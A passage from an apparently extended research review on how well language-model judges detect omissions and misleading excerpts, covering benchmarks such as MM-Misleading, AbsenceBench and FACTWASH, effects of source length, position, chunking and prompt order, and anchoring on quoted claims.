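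GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on items with invented content but only 0.533 on those with omissions. The best model on omissions, the Korean model kt-midm-2.0, scored 0.614, and the average across all 13 models was 0.450. If half the texts were faulty, a model that accepted all of them would score 0.33, so many models were not far above that level.

One summary of a Supreme Court decision correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, but it left out the court's rejection of the lower court's reasoning and the evidence about the party's capacity. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary. The model may have missed the omissions, but the form of the question could also have contributed. Models had to decide whether a statement was true or false, and a summary can be true in every sentence yet omit something essential. They also had at most 64 tokens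 for their answer, which left little room to compare a summary with a full decision.

Completeness is also the wrong standard for an excerpt. The sentence in the invented trial report that gives 120 deaths in each group is a fair excerpt, but a judge scoring completeness would mark it down because it omits the number of patients and their treatment.

### Headlines judged against whole articles

Headlines come closer to this problem because many people read them without the article. An editor usually writes the headline rather than copying it from the text, but the judge still compares what readers would learn from the part with what they would learn from the whole. Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave three models the headline and text of 60 news articles and asked whether the headline was misleading. One headline linked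 hot tea to a higher risk of oesophageal cancer. The article said that any very hot drink could raise the risk, so readers who saw only the headline might wrongly think that switching to coffee would keep them safe.

Three annotators selected the articles, aiming for 30 with misleading headlines and 30 without, and reviewed one another's choices. The table shows how many headlines each model labeled misleading.

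| Annotators who called the headline misleading | Headlines | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| One | 10 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Two | 9 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All three | 18 | 15 | 11 | 17 |

The three annotators disagreed on 19 of the 60 headlines. Of their 180 labels, 82 were "misleading" (45.6%). These counts are enough to calculate a version of kappa for three or more raters. Chance agreement is 0.456² + 0.544² ≈ 0.504. All three pairs of annotators agreed on each of the 41 unanimous headlines, and one pair in three agreed on each of the other 19, so observed agreement is (41 + 19/3) / 60 ≈ 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.789 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.57. This is lower than the kappa for the citation judgements, although the sample is small.

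ChatGPT-4's verdicts matched the annotators' quite closely. It called 4% of headlines misleading when no annotator did, 20% when one did, 33% when two did and 83% when three did. ChatGPT-3.5 called 55 of the 60 headlines misleading, so it caught nearly all of the misleading ones but was useless for separating them from the rest.

The measured accuracy depends heavily on how many annotators must call a headline misleading. Rony and colleagues required only one. Under that rule, the counts in the table give ChatGPT-4 an accuracy of 70%. The same verdicts would be 80% accurate if a majority had to agree, and 85% if all three annotators did. The paper reports 88%, which doesn't match any of these rules. The models are also old, so the study is more useful as a record of human disagreement than as a guide to current performance.

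A later study, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), compared labels from Llama 3.3 70B with the majority label of three annotators on four tasks. The correlation was strongest for deceptive titles, followed by misinformation (0.87), bias (0.76) and propaganda (0.75). The researchers suggest this is because a judge can compare a title directly with its article, while bias has no reference text. That is encouraging for excerpt judges, which also have a text to compare with. However, a majority label does not show whether the third annotator disagreed.

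MM-Misleading, the collection of news previews mentioned earlier, is the closest existing benchmark to a test of fair representation. Li, Wu and colleagues built it from real headlines and pictures for *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026). In separate calls, a model describes what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the article. The model then decides whether the preview leaves out something that substantially changes the reader's understanding. In one example, a preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, while the article focuses on public concern that aggressive operations are affecting ordinary immigrants.

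The omissions are natural, but models supplied the labels. Li and colleagues kept a preview only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 gave it the same label. They also removed misleading previews that a small change to the headline could not fix. Three people then checked the 1,000 previews in the test set and agreed closely with one another and with the labels (kappa of at least 0.81, accuracy above 94%). Much of this agreement may come from the selection, which removed previews that the two models disagreed on and that people would probably have disagreed on too.

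Half of the test previews are misleading. The last column of the table below shows what each model's precision would be if only 4.9% were misleading, the rate in the copied summaries. The true rate for news previews could be quite different.

| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Other previews passed | Accuracy | Alarms that would be right at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% | 68% | 30% |
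| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 60% | 70% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 81% | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% | 86% | 49% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 84% | 86% | 22% |

Li and colleagues trained OMGuard, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, for this task. It matches the accuracy of a model almost 30 times its size and catches more misleading previews. But at the lower rate, more than three quarters of its alarms would be false, compared with about half for the larger model. The two smaller models without special training have almost the same accuracy, but one misses most misleading previews and the other flags 40% of the fair ones. Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length tended to treat minor differences between preview and article as misleading. Of the two large Qwen models, the reasoning version caught no more misleading previews than the other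 and raised nearly five times as many false alarms.

No published benchmark seems to combine verbatim excerpts, long sources and human labels of whether the excerpts are fair. The copied summaries have human labels, but they come from short sources and often join several passages. MM-Misleading compares two readings in the right way, but its previews contain pictures and headlines that are not quotations. The legal benchmarks use real court documents, but they test whether a statement is supported or complete, not whether an excerpt is fair.

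### Judge error or reasonable disagreement

Judges sometimes differ from human labels because they missed something, and sometimes because careful readers disagree about the case. ChatGPT-4 failed to flag three of the 18 headlines that all three annotators found misleading. The largest Qwen model missed 24% of the misleading previews in MM-Misleading, even though the benchmark had been limited to fairly clear cases. These misses are hard to attribute to ambiguity, and the poor results on planted omissions also suggest that judges make real errors.

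The copied summaries show how much the other explanation could matter. A summary counted as misleading only if both annotators said so, and by that standard the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity raised 152 false alarms. But 70 of the summaries that counted as acceptable had been called misleading by one annotator. If 35 of the false alarms concerned these disputed summaries, at least one annotator would have supported nearly half of the judge's alarms, compared with the 32% that both supported.

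Human labels can also be wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed cases in which models had disagreed with annotators about whether a statement argued for or against a position. The annotator was wrong in 4 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 1 of 31 for GPT-4o, usually because the statement's stance was unclear outside the original discussion. In the legal study by Liu and colleagues, the system found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. A benchmark that treats the original text as correct would count these as false alarms. Such cases are worth checking, but they are too few to explain most of the disagreement.

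Xu and colleagues found that a panel of three judges rarely outperformed its best member, partly because the judges' agreement with one another was close to random. If judges disagree because their instructions are vague, clearer instructions should help. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They identified the parts of the scoring instructions that divided the judges most and had a model rewrite those parts.

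On a set of expert-rated news summaries, the rewriting increased agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced little of this gain. But the judges' correlation with the expert ratings did not improve; it changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and of dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Models can therefore interpret an instruction in the same way as each other but differently from people, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that a label is right.

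A benchmark for excerpts could avoid some of these problems by recording every annotator's answer and reporting results separately for unanimous and disputed cases. A judge that disagrees with unanimous annotators is probably wrong, but uncertainty about a disputed case may be reasonable. Researchers could also have one group rate the claim from the excerpt alone and another rate it from the whole source, instead of asking annotators whether the excerpt is "misleading". The difference between the groups' average ratings would measure how far the excerpt shifts readers' beliefs, and the spread within each group would show how much readers of the same text differ.

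## Long sources: length, position and omission

The copied summaries and misleading headlines came from news articles, which a model can read in a few seconds. A trial report or court ruling is often much longer, and the passage that qualifies an excerpt may be a single sentence. Giving a judge the whole source makes it possible to catch an unfair excerpt, but the judge can still make several kinds of mistakes.

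### Three ways to miss a qualifying passage

Suppose a judge reads the whole invented trial report and still decides that the subgroup sentence fairly supports the claim that the treatment saves lives. There are three possible explanations:

- The judge never found the main result. If someone asks how many patients died in each group, it gives a wrong answer or none.
- The judge found the main result but gave it too little weight. It can report the 120 deaths in each group, yet it still rates the claim as probably true.
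- The judge did not notice that the excerpt lacks the main result. It rates the claim as probably false, but overlooks that someone who reads only the excerpt has no reason to doubt it.

These failures need different remedies, and a simple model shows how they combine. Let f be the share of unfair excerpts for which the judge finds the qualifying passage. Let w be the share of those for which it gives the passage enough weight, and n the share of those for which it notices that the excerpt lacks the passage. If the judge flags an excerpt only when all three steps succeed,

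recall = f × w × n.

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, recall is their product, 54%. A perfect search would raise recall to 60%, while a judge that always noticed the omission would raise it to 72%. A developer who responds to low recall by buying a better search tool may therefore gain little.

### Moving one passage through a source

An experiment could measure the three steps separately. A researcher would start with 100 reports of 5,000 words, each containing one sentence that makes a particular excerpt unfair. The sentence has to make sense anywhere in the report, such as "All results for patients under 50 come from an exploratory analysis and may be due to chance." The researcher would place it at ten points, from near the beginning to near the end, and leave everything else unchanged.

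The judge would do three tasks for each version, in separate calls: copy the sentence that describes how reliable the results for younger patients are, read the whole report and rate how likely the claim is, and decide whether the excerpt is fair. Its answers would point to the cause of each miss.

| Copies the sentence | Rating of the claim | Verdict on the excerpt | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
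| No | High | Fair | It never found the sentence |
| Yes | High | Fair | It gave the sentence too little weight |
| Yes | Low | Fair | It did not notice that the excerpt lacks the sentence |
| Yes | Low | Unfair | No failure |

The researcher would also give the judge just the excerpt and the qualifying sentence, to decide what counts as a high rating. If the judge rates the claim at 30% with this short prompt and 70% with the whole report, the extra text has weakened the sentence's effect. If both ratings are 70%, the judge treats the sentence as unimportant even in the short prompt, so shortening the source won't help.

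The experiment also needs versions of the source in which a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the qualifying one. The excerpt is fair to those versions, so any flags are false alarms. Without these versions, a judge that called every excerpt unfair would get a perfect score.

Asking the judge for the sentence directly could exaggerate how often it finds the sentence, because the question reveals what to look for. The researcher should therefore also check whether the judge mentions the sentence when explaining its verdict.

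To test length, the researcher would add neutral text until each report had 10,000, 20,000 and then 40,000 words, keeping the qualifying sentence halfway through. This would also move that sentence further from the quoted one, so a second set of reports could keep the distance fixed by adding text before and after the two sentences but not between them. Total length would be the likely cause if recall fell equally in both sets, and distance would be if it fell only in the first.

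With 100 reports, a recall of 50% at one position has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between positions could be due to chance. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on excerpts, but researchers have tested parts of it on other tasks.

### Evidence on position

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models make less use of information in the middle of a long input than at the beginning or end. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also affects a model that rates summaries. GPT-4o read long sources and decided whether summary sentences were faithful to them. The researchers compared its ratings with human labels, then moved the documents or sections most similar to the summary to the top, middle or bottom of the source and repeated the test. The table shows balanced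 accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Collection | Original order | Similar text at the top | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| ChemSumm (chemistry papers) | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| MultiNews (groups of news articles) | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
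| DiverseSumm (groups of news articles) | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

Wan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has the lost-in-the-middle problem when it rates summaries. The figures support this only weakly. The middle was the worst of the three placements in only two of the five collections, and the averages across all five are 63.3% for the top, 61.7% for the middle and 63.1% for the bottom.

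The MultiNews results suggest that some of the variation is chance. The articles were already in random order, so the original arrangement had no advantage or disadvantage. Yet every rearrangement raised accuracy by at least 4.5 points, on a collection of only 90 summaries. Order clearly can change a model's ratings, but these data don't show that any one position is reliably worse.

The study also moved whole documents or sections that resembled the summary. A sentence that qualifies an excerpt may share few words with it and so could be harder to find at any position.

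Position had a more consistent effect on model-written summaries. Across six collections, these summaries tended to be most faithful to the documents at the beginning, or at both the beginning and the end. A developer who has a model summarise a long source before judging an excerpt therefore risks a summary that distorts a qualification from the middle.

### Evidence on length

A model may find the right passage and still use it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They put the information needed for a task at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text between them. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct.

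Llama-3.1-8B passed this strict test on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems when the input was 30,000 tokens long, as good a result as with the short versions, but its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%. On a simpler task, adding up three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by 59 points from 96% once the input reached about 7,000 tokens, while its score for reciting the list fell by 8 points.

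The extra text lowered accuracy even when it contained nothing distracting. In one example, Du and colleagues added 25,000 spaces to a problem that said x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. The model reproduced all three equations correctly, but its answer was that x3 could not be found because the value of x2 was missing. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens, so that the model could attend only to the relevant information and the question.

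These examples resemble cases where a judge quotes a qualifying passage correctly but does not change its verdict. Unlike a sum, however, the weight of a caveat is a matter of degree and has no single right answer. The study did not test whether a longer source makes a model less responsive to caveats.

The effect was also much smaller in most commercial models. With 30,000 added spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but the paper gives identical rows of figures for Claude on two other tasks, so its results need checking. All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a model from 2026.

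As a simple remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model first recite the relevant information, then answer from a new, shorter prompt that contains only that information and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER, a set of long-input tasks, by up to 4%. An excerpt judge that searches for a qualifying passage and weighs it in a separate call works in much the same way. The remedy can't help if the model recites the wrong passage.

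### Finding deleted text

To recognise an omission, a judge must compare two texts and find what one of them lacks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of this task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of changes to computer code, then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

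| Model | Average | Poems | Code changes | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 30.9 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 40.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 35.7 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 48.1 |

The scores are F1 scores out of 100. They are surprisingly low for a task that a short program could do perfectly by comparing the lines. When Fu and colleagues added lines instead of deleting them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all found nearly every addition to the poems. Without reasoning, the same models scored 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 on deletions from poems. Part of this difference may be because the added lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem even without the original for comparison.

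Fu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of its input to the others. A deleted line leaves this mechanism nothing to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation, although the marker also shows exactly where each deletion is.

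Longer poems were harder, but length had little relation to the scores for number sequences and code. Two other findings are more useful for designing a judge. All three models that the researchers examined further did worse on poems when the instructions came after the texts instead of before them, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score falling from 78.8 to 66.1. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because scattered gaps are harder to follow than long ones.

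Later scores are scarce. Models from the original study hold the top four places on the project's results page, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, on a site that collects benchmark results, lists an entry from May 2026 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pipeline that uses code. Its scores are 98.6 for poems, 100 for number sequences and 44.7 for code changes. If the entry is accurate, using code largely solves the poem and number-sequence tasks, as expected, since a simple program can compare the texts.

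Software can find the excerpt in the source by string matching and mark everything else as unseen by the reader. Marking deletions helped models in AbsenceBench, so this is worth trying, but it would not show the judge which unseen passages matter. Listing the missing lines instead would be useless, because the list would contain almost the whole source.

### Additions are easier to catch than omissions

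Models also struggle to detect omissions when they don't have the complete version to compare against. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write and review answer keys. In one task, the correct key is all the words in a given list that contain a double letter. The researchers planted errors in keys and found that models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

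A reviewer can examine a wrongly included word, but has to think of a missing word to notice its absence. A reviewer that often objects to correct keys will seem to detect more errors than it does, so in one comparison Chen and colleagues subtracted these false alarms. The adjusted detection rates were 30% for additions and 9% for omissions, and the uncertainty range for omissions includes zero.

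The experiment used answer keys such as word lists, not documents, and its main results come from models answering in one attempt without reasoning. Reasoning made a large difference in a related test, which compared how well models judge individual words with how well they write the complete list. With reasoning, the gap between GPT-5.1's two F1 scores shrank from 0.259 to 0.008. But that task had a simple rule for what belongs on the list, and no simple rule identifies the passages that make an excerpt misleading.

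Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar difference when judges compared notes of medical consultations with the transcripts. The researchers took notes they had checked against the transcripts and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering one fact. The main test used 293 pairs of notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

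Eight versions of a judge scored the notes. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether anything important was missing. They also differed in whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and in whether they ran once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, counting a tie as half a success, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

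Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, including complete ones. When the judge gave one yes-or-no answer per note, this instruction raised the share of omissions it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of complete notes it flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Adding "check for missing context" to an excerpt judge's prompt could have the same effect.

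People may not have the same weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about a quarter to a third of the other errors. The material was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Some of the missed omissions are also excusable, because in 57 of the 293 pairs another part of the note still stated the removed fact. But the best of the eight judges reached only 0.69 even on notes that no longer contained the fact at all.

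The judges did better with a procedure in which a model lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one. One system that did this in several calls caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2% when the model had room to reason, but caught 23.0% and wrongly flagged 21.9% when it didn't. The researchers chose the thresholds for the two better results after seeing data, so results on new notes might be worse.

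The eight judges ran on one GPT-family model without reasoning, and a stronger setup would probably do better. The researchers repeated two designs on a Gemini-family model and found the same difference, with scores of 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions against about 0.95 for the other errors. The lead author works at a company that sells such checks, and the company's own judge also did poorly in the tests, scoring 0.52 on omissions.

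For excerpts, which aren't meant to be complete, the list procedure should be changed to include only facts that would change the reader's view of the claim. One simple version of the procedure listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes for leaving some out, so it would probably flag every excerpt.

### Splitting a source into chunks

Dedicated inference models have a more basic problem with long sources, because their developers usually train them on short texts. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) gives average lengths of 16 to 80 tokens for the evidence in widely used training sets. The long documents in its own benchmark averaged 2,566 tokens. Training on long texts helps. In *LawngNLI* (2022), a study of legal texts, the best model with such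 training was 5 percentage points more accurate on long passages than the best model without it.

Developers more often split the source and combine the scores of the parts. As *TRUE* (2022) explains, a method called SummaC splits both the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pair. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these. If the source has chunks c1 to ck, and e is the entailment score that a model gives a claim h, the rule for one claim is

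score(h) = max of e(c1, h), e(c2, h), …, e(ck, h).

Adding a chunk can raise this maximum but never lower it. This is why a misleading claim could pass when a developer split the invented trial report into paragraphs.

Other ways of combining the scores don't solve the problem. Suppose a source has 20 chunks, one of which supports the claim and scores 0.95. In the fair case, the other 19 are irrelevant and score 0.05 each. In the unfair case, one of those 19 is a qualifying passage that scores 0.01.

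| Rule | Score in the fair case | Score in the unfair case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average score | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Lowest score | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The average hardly changes, and both of the lowest scores would count as "not supported". An entailment model gives low scores both to irrelevant passages and to passages that qualify the excerpt, so its scores barely distinguish the two.

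Wan and colleagues nevertheless recommend taking the highest score. On their eight collections of summaries, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck reached an average balanced accuracy of 63.3% with the highest score, 58.1% with the average and 56.5% with the lowest. GPT-4o reached 64.1% with the whole source. The highest score also doesn't depend on the order of the chunks, but for an excerpt judge, that advantage doesn't make up for ignoring qualifications.

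A developer could also look for chunks that contradict the claim. SentLI, one of the methods that Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini compared, selects the sentences that score highest for entailment and for contradiction, then judges the claim against all of them together. It might find the main result of the invented trial, but it could easily miss "Analyses by age were exploratory", because that sentence weakens the evidence that the treatment lowers deaths in patients under 50 without contradicting the claim.

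Benchmarks can favor checkers that ignore contradictions. SummaC originally combined entailment and contradiction scores, but Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini got much better results on their benchmarks with entailment alone. A developer who tuned a checker on these benchmarks would probably remove the contradiction score, which is the part most likely to detect a conflict within the source.

Larger chunks would keep more qualifying passages together with the text they qualify, but often not enough of them. Zhang and her co-authors found that when a summary sentence combined several sentences from a government report, those sentences were spread over at least 15 sentences of the report in 64% of cases. A caveat can be just as far from the result it concerns, or much further if it is in an appendix.

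The amount of source text also changes the score. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini took summary sentences that people had labelled unfaithful and gave an entailment model between one and ten source sentences as evidence. The average score rose as they added sentences, even though each new one was less relevant than the last. The score apparently depended on length and shared words as well as meaning.

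With whole documents, the method made the opposite error and gave most faithful sentences from long sources scores close to zero. It divided each document into pieces short enough for the model and averaged their scores, so irrelevant pieces lowered the result. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore be too lenient with ten selected sentences and far too strict with an average over a whole report. A developer who changes the size of the pieces or how their scores are combined has to set the threshold again.

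## Anchoring on the quoted claim

Anchoring is the tendency to let the quoted claim steer the reading of the source. It is one possible reason a judge finds a qualifying passage but gives it too little weight. In the invented trial, a judge whose prompt contains the claim "the treatment saves lives" might look for support, find the subgroup paragraph and treat the main result as a detail. It might also confirm that the quoted sentence is in the report without considering what a patient would conclude from that sentence.

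The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen. Earlier material can also push a judgement in the opposite direction, an effect called contrast. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found both effects in models that made decisions after reading about earlier cases. The recorded outcomes of those cases produced anchoring, while their facts produced contrast. A striking excerpt could therefore make a judge stricter about the rest of the source, so anchoring has to be measured rather than assumed.

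### Other causes of the same error

A judge may wrongly approve the subgroup sentence for reasons other than anchoring. It may be agreeing with the user, relying on its priors, or missing the main result. Each cause needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Say that a stranger made the claim and the user has no opinion | The error disappears |
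| Prior belief | Ask about the claim without the report | The model already rates the claim as likely |
| Failure to find text | Ask for the number of deaths in each group | The model gives a wrong answer or none |
| Anchoring | Ask what the report found about deaths, without stating the claim | The model correctly reports no effect |

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes agreeing with a user from being misled by a question. It defines a framing effect as a change in a model's answers when the wording of a question changes but the evidence stays the same. Anchoring is the framing effect caused by adding the quoted claim to the question.

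Any change of wording can alter some verdicts, though. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges two prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten questions. For several questions, switching prompts changed which answer the judge preferred in most runs. A test of anchoring therefore needs several neutral prompts that omit the claim, to show how much verdicts vary with wording alone.

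A test for anchoring also needs to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the excerpt that comes with it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies how earlier scores affect judges, and its design is useful here. One condition gives the judge no history, another presents the text as a revision, and a third adds the earlier score. A test on excerpts could similarly compare judges given the source alone, the source with the excerpt, and the source with both the excerpt and the claim.

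### Reading order

Most current language models process text from left to right. The model's internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it:

h_t = f(x_1, x_2, …, x_t).

If the claim comes first, it can affect how the model encodes every sentence of the source. If the source comes first, its encoding doesn't depend on the claim, so a developer can also reuse it for other claims. The model can still anchor on the claim in this order, because it can draw on both texts when it writes its verdict.

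Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models with up to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage at all, although they could still recite the options almost perfectly.

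Two further tests support the explanation based on left-to-right processing. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they put the passage last and repeated the options after it, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%. Models such as BERT, which process text in both directions, showed almost no difference between the two orders.

The effect also appeared in Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, which scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0, so a judge that reasons before giving its verdict may depend much less on where the passage appears.

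These results favour putting the source first, but they don't demonstrate anchoring. The models did badly because they had encoded the options without the passage, and the study did not test whether the options distorted their reading of the passage. The two problems could look alike in an excerpt judge, since a model that barely uses the report will judge the claim by how plausible it sounds.

Changing the order also changes where the evidence appears in the prompt. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models generally verified claims more accurately when the evidence was near the beginning or end. An order test should therefore use filler text to keep the source in the same position.

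Models in AbsenceBench did better on poems when the instructions came before the texts. A sensible prompt would describe the general task first, then give the source, the excerpt and the claim, and finally repeat the question. Nobody seems to have tested this order on excerpts.

### Notes that keep the claim and lose the doubt

Some evidence suggests that judges check a claim but overlook the impression it leaves. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied cases where an AI assistant's notes on a conversation keep a claim but lose who said it, how sure they were or when it applied. In one example, an assistant hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a flat statement that Alice has become an administrator. A later step relies on the note to give her access she never had.

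Kwon built a rule-based gate to catch such notes. It matches each sentence in a note with the source sentence that shares the most content words, then uses word lists to check whether the note has dropped a hedge, an attribution, a negation, a condition or a date. Two further checks deal with arithmetic.

For comparison, Kwon gave two Claude models the source and the note and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. The table shows the results on 44 real notes (20 misleading) and 46 adversarial items (26 misleading).

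| Notes | Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Rule-based gate | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Real | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Real | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | Rule-based gate | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Haiku found only six of the 20 misleading real notes, while the gate found 19. On the adversarial items, whose phrasing was unfamiliar to the gate, Haiku found 24 of 26 and the gate found 15. Haiku could evidently detect a dropped hedge, and it did best when the source marked uncertainty plainly, with words such as "rumor has it".

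When the judges passed a misleading note, they explained that it captured the "core fact" or kept the key information. They had apparently checked whether the note kept the claim, although Kwon had asked about its effect on a reader. An excerpt judge would make the same mistake if it confirmed only that deaths were 40% lower in the subgroup.

However, Kwon did not run a controlled test of anchoring. The judges always saw the note, so we don't know how they would have read the source without it. Their explanations may not describe how they reached their verdicts, and a differently worded question might have produced better verdicts. The notes also paraphrased the source, whereas a verbatim excerpt keeps any hedge that appears in the passage it copies.

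Another weakness is that Kwon alone assigned the labels. On a separate set of notes from business emails, Kwon relabelled 40 items without seeing the first labels and gave 28 the same label (kappa 0.47). The gate's recall of 0.95 is probably too high, because Kwon had used the live-run notes to set one of its thresholds. On the email notes, only 34% of the gate's flags were correct. Most of the bad notes in that set contained invented or inferred claims, which the gate was not designed to find.

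### A witness that sees one sentence

Kwon also designed a component, which he calls a witness, that cannot anchor on the note. A language model receives a single sentence, without the sentence it will be compared with, and answers whether it expresses uncertainty and whether it attributes the claim to someone. The model must copy the words that led to each "yes", and software discards the answer if those words are not in the sentence. Ordinary code then compares the source with the note and decides the verdict.

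On 200 sentences for each question, the witness found 79% of hedges and 60% of attributions, while the word list found 62% and 45%. Precision was nearly the same for both. These figures measure performance on isolated sentences, not how many misleading notes the whole system catches.

In the released tool, the witness can only withdraw or soften a flag. Kwon tried letting it raise flags as well, and recall on the adversarial items reached 93%. On real notes, the witness raised three flags, and all were wrong. An earlier prompt had scored 100% on the adversarial items only because it contained phrases copied from the test.

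The comparison step would need to change for excerpts, because a copied sentence matches itself in the source and code that looks for a lost hedge will find no difference. The gate checks neighbouring sentences for hedges, so it would catch a remark such as "Not sure though" straight after the quoted words, but it would miss "Analyses by age were exploratory" ten pages later. A witness could label that sentence as a limitation without seeing the claim, but another step would still have to connect it to the excerpt.

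### Leading questions

Kim, Bean and colleagues tested nine open models on questions from law, finance and medicine. They kept the facts the same and changed whether the question named the right answer, a wrong one or neither. In one legal example, the model read about a customer who wanted to sue a national chain and did not know where to file. The leading question was whether this was a "consumer" problem, when the correct category was "courts".

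Nine models scored 55–62% on multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, 70–90% when the question named the right answer, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Seven of the nine scored lower when the question named a wrong answer than when the wording was neutral. Larger models answered more consistently when the question named a wrong answer.

A misleading reason did much less harm when the question was neutral. Gemma 3 4B was 78% accurate when a neutral question came with a reason that pointed to a wrong answer, but 29% accurate when the question named the wrong answer and gave no reason. This suggests that asking "Does the report show that the treatment saves lives?" is riskier than asking a neutral question with the same background. The models had to answer immediately, in a few tokens, so letting them reason first might reduce the effect.

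### Labels and earlier verdicts

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges follow labels that have nothing to do with the evidence. Five models with seven to nine billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. One summary was labelled as coming from a language model and the other from an older extractive system.

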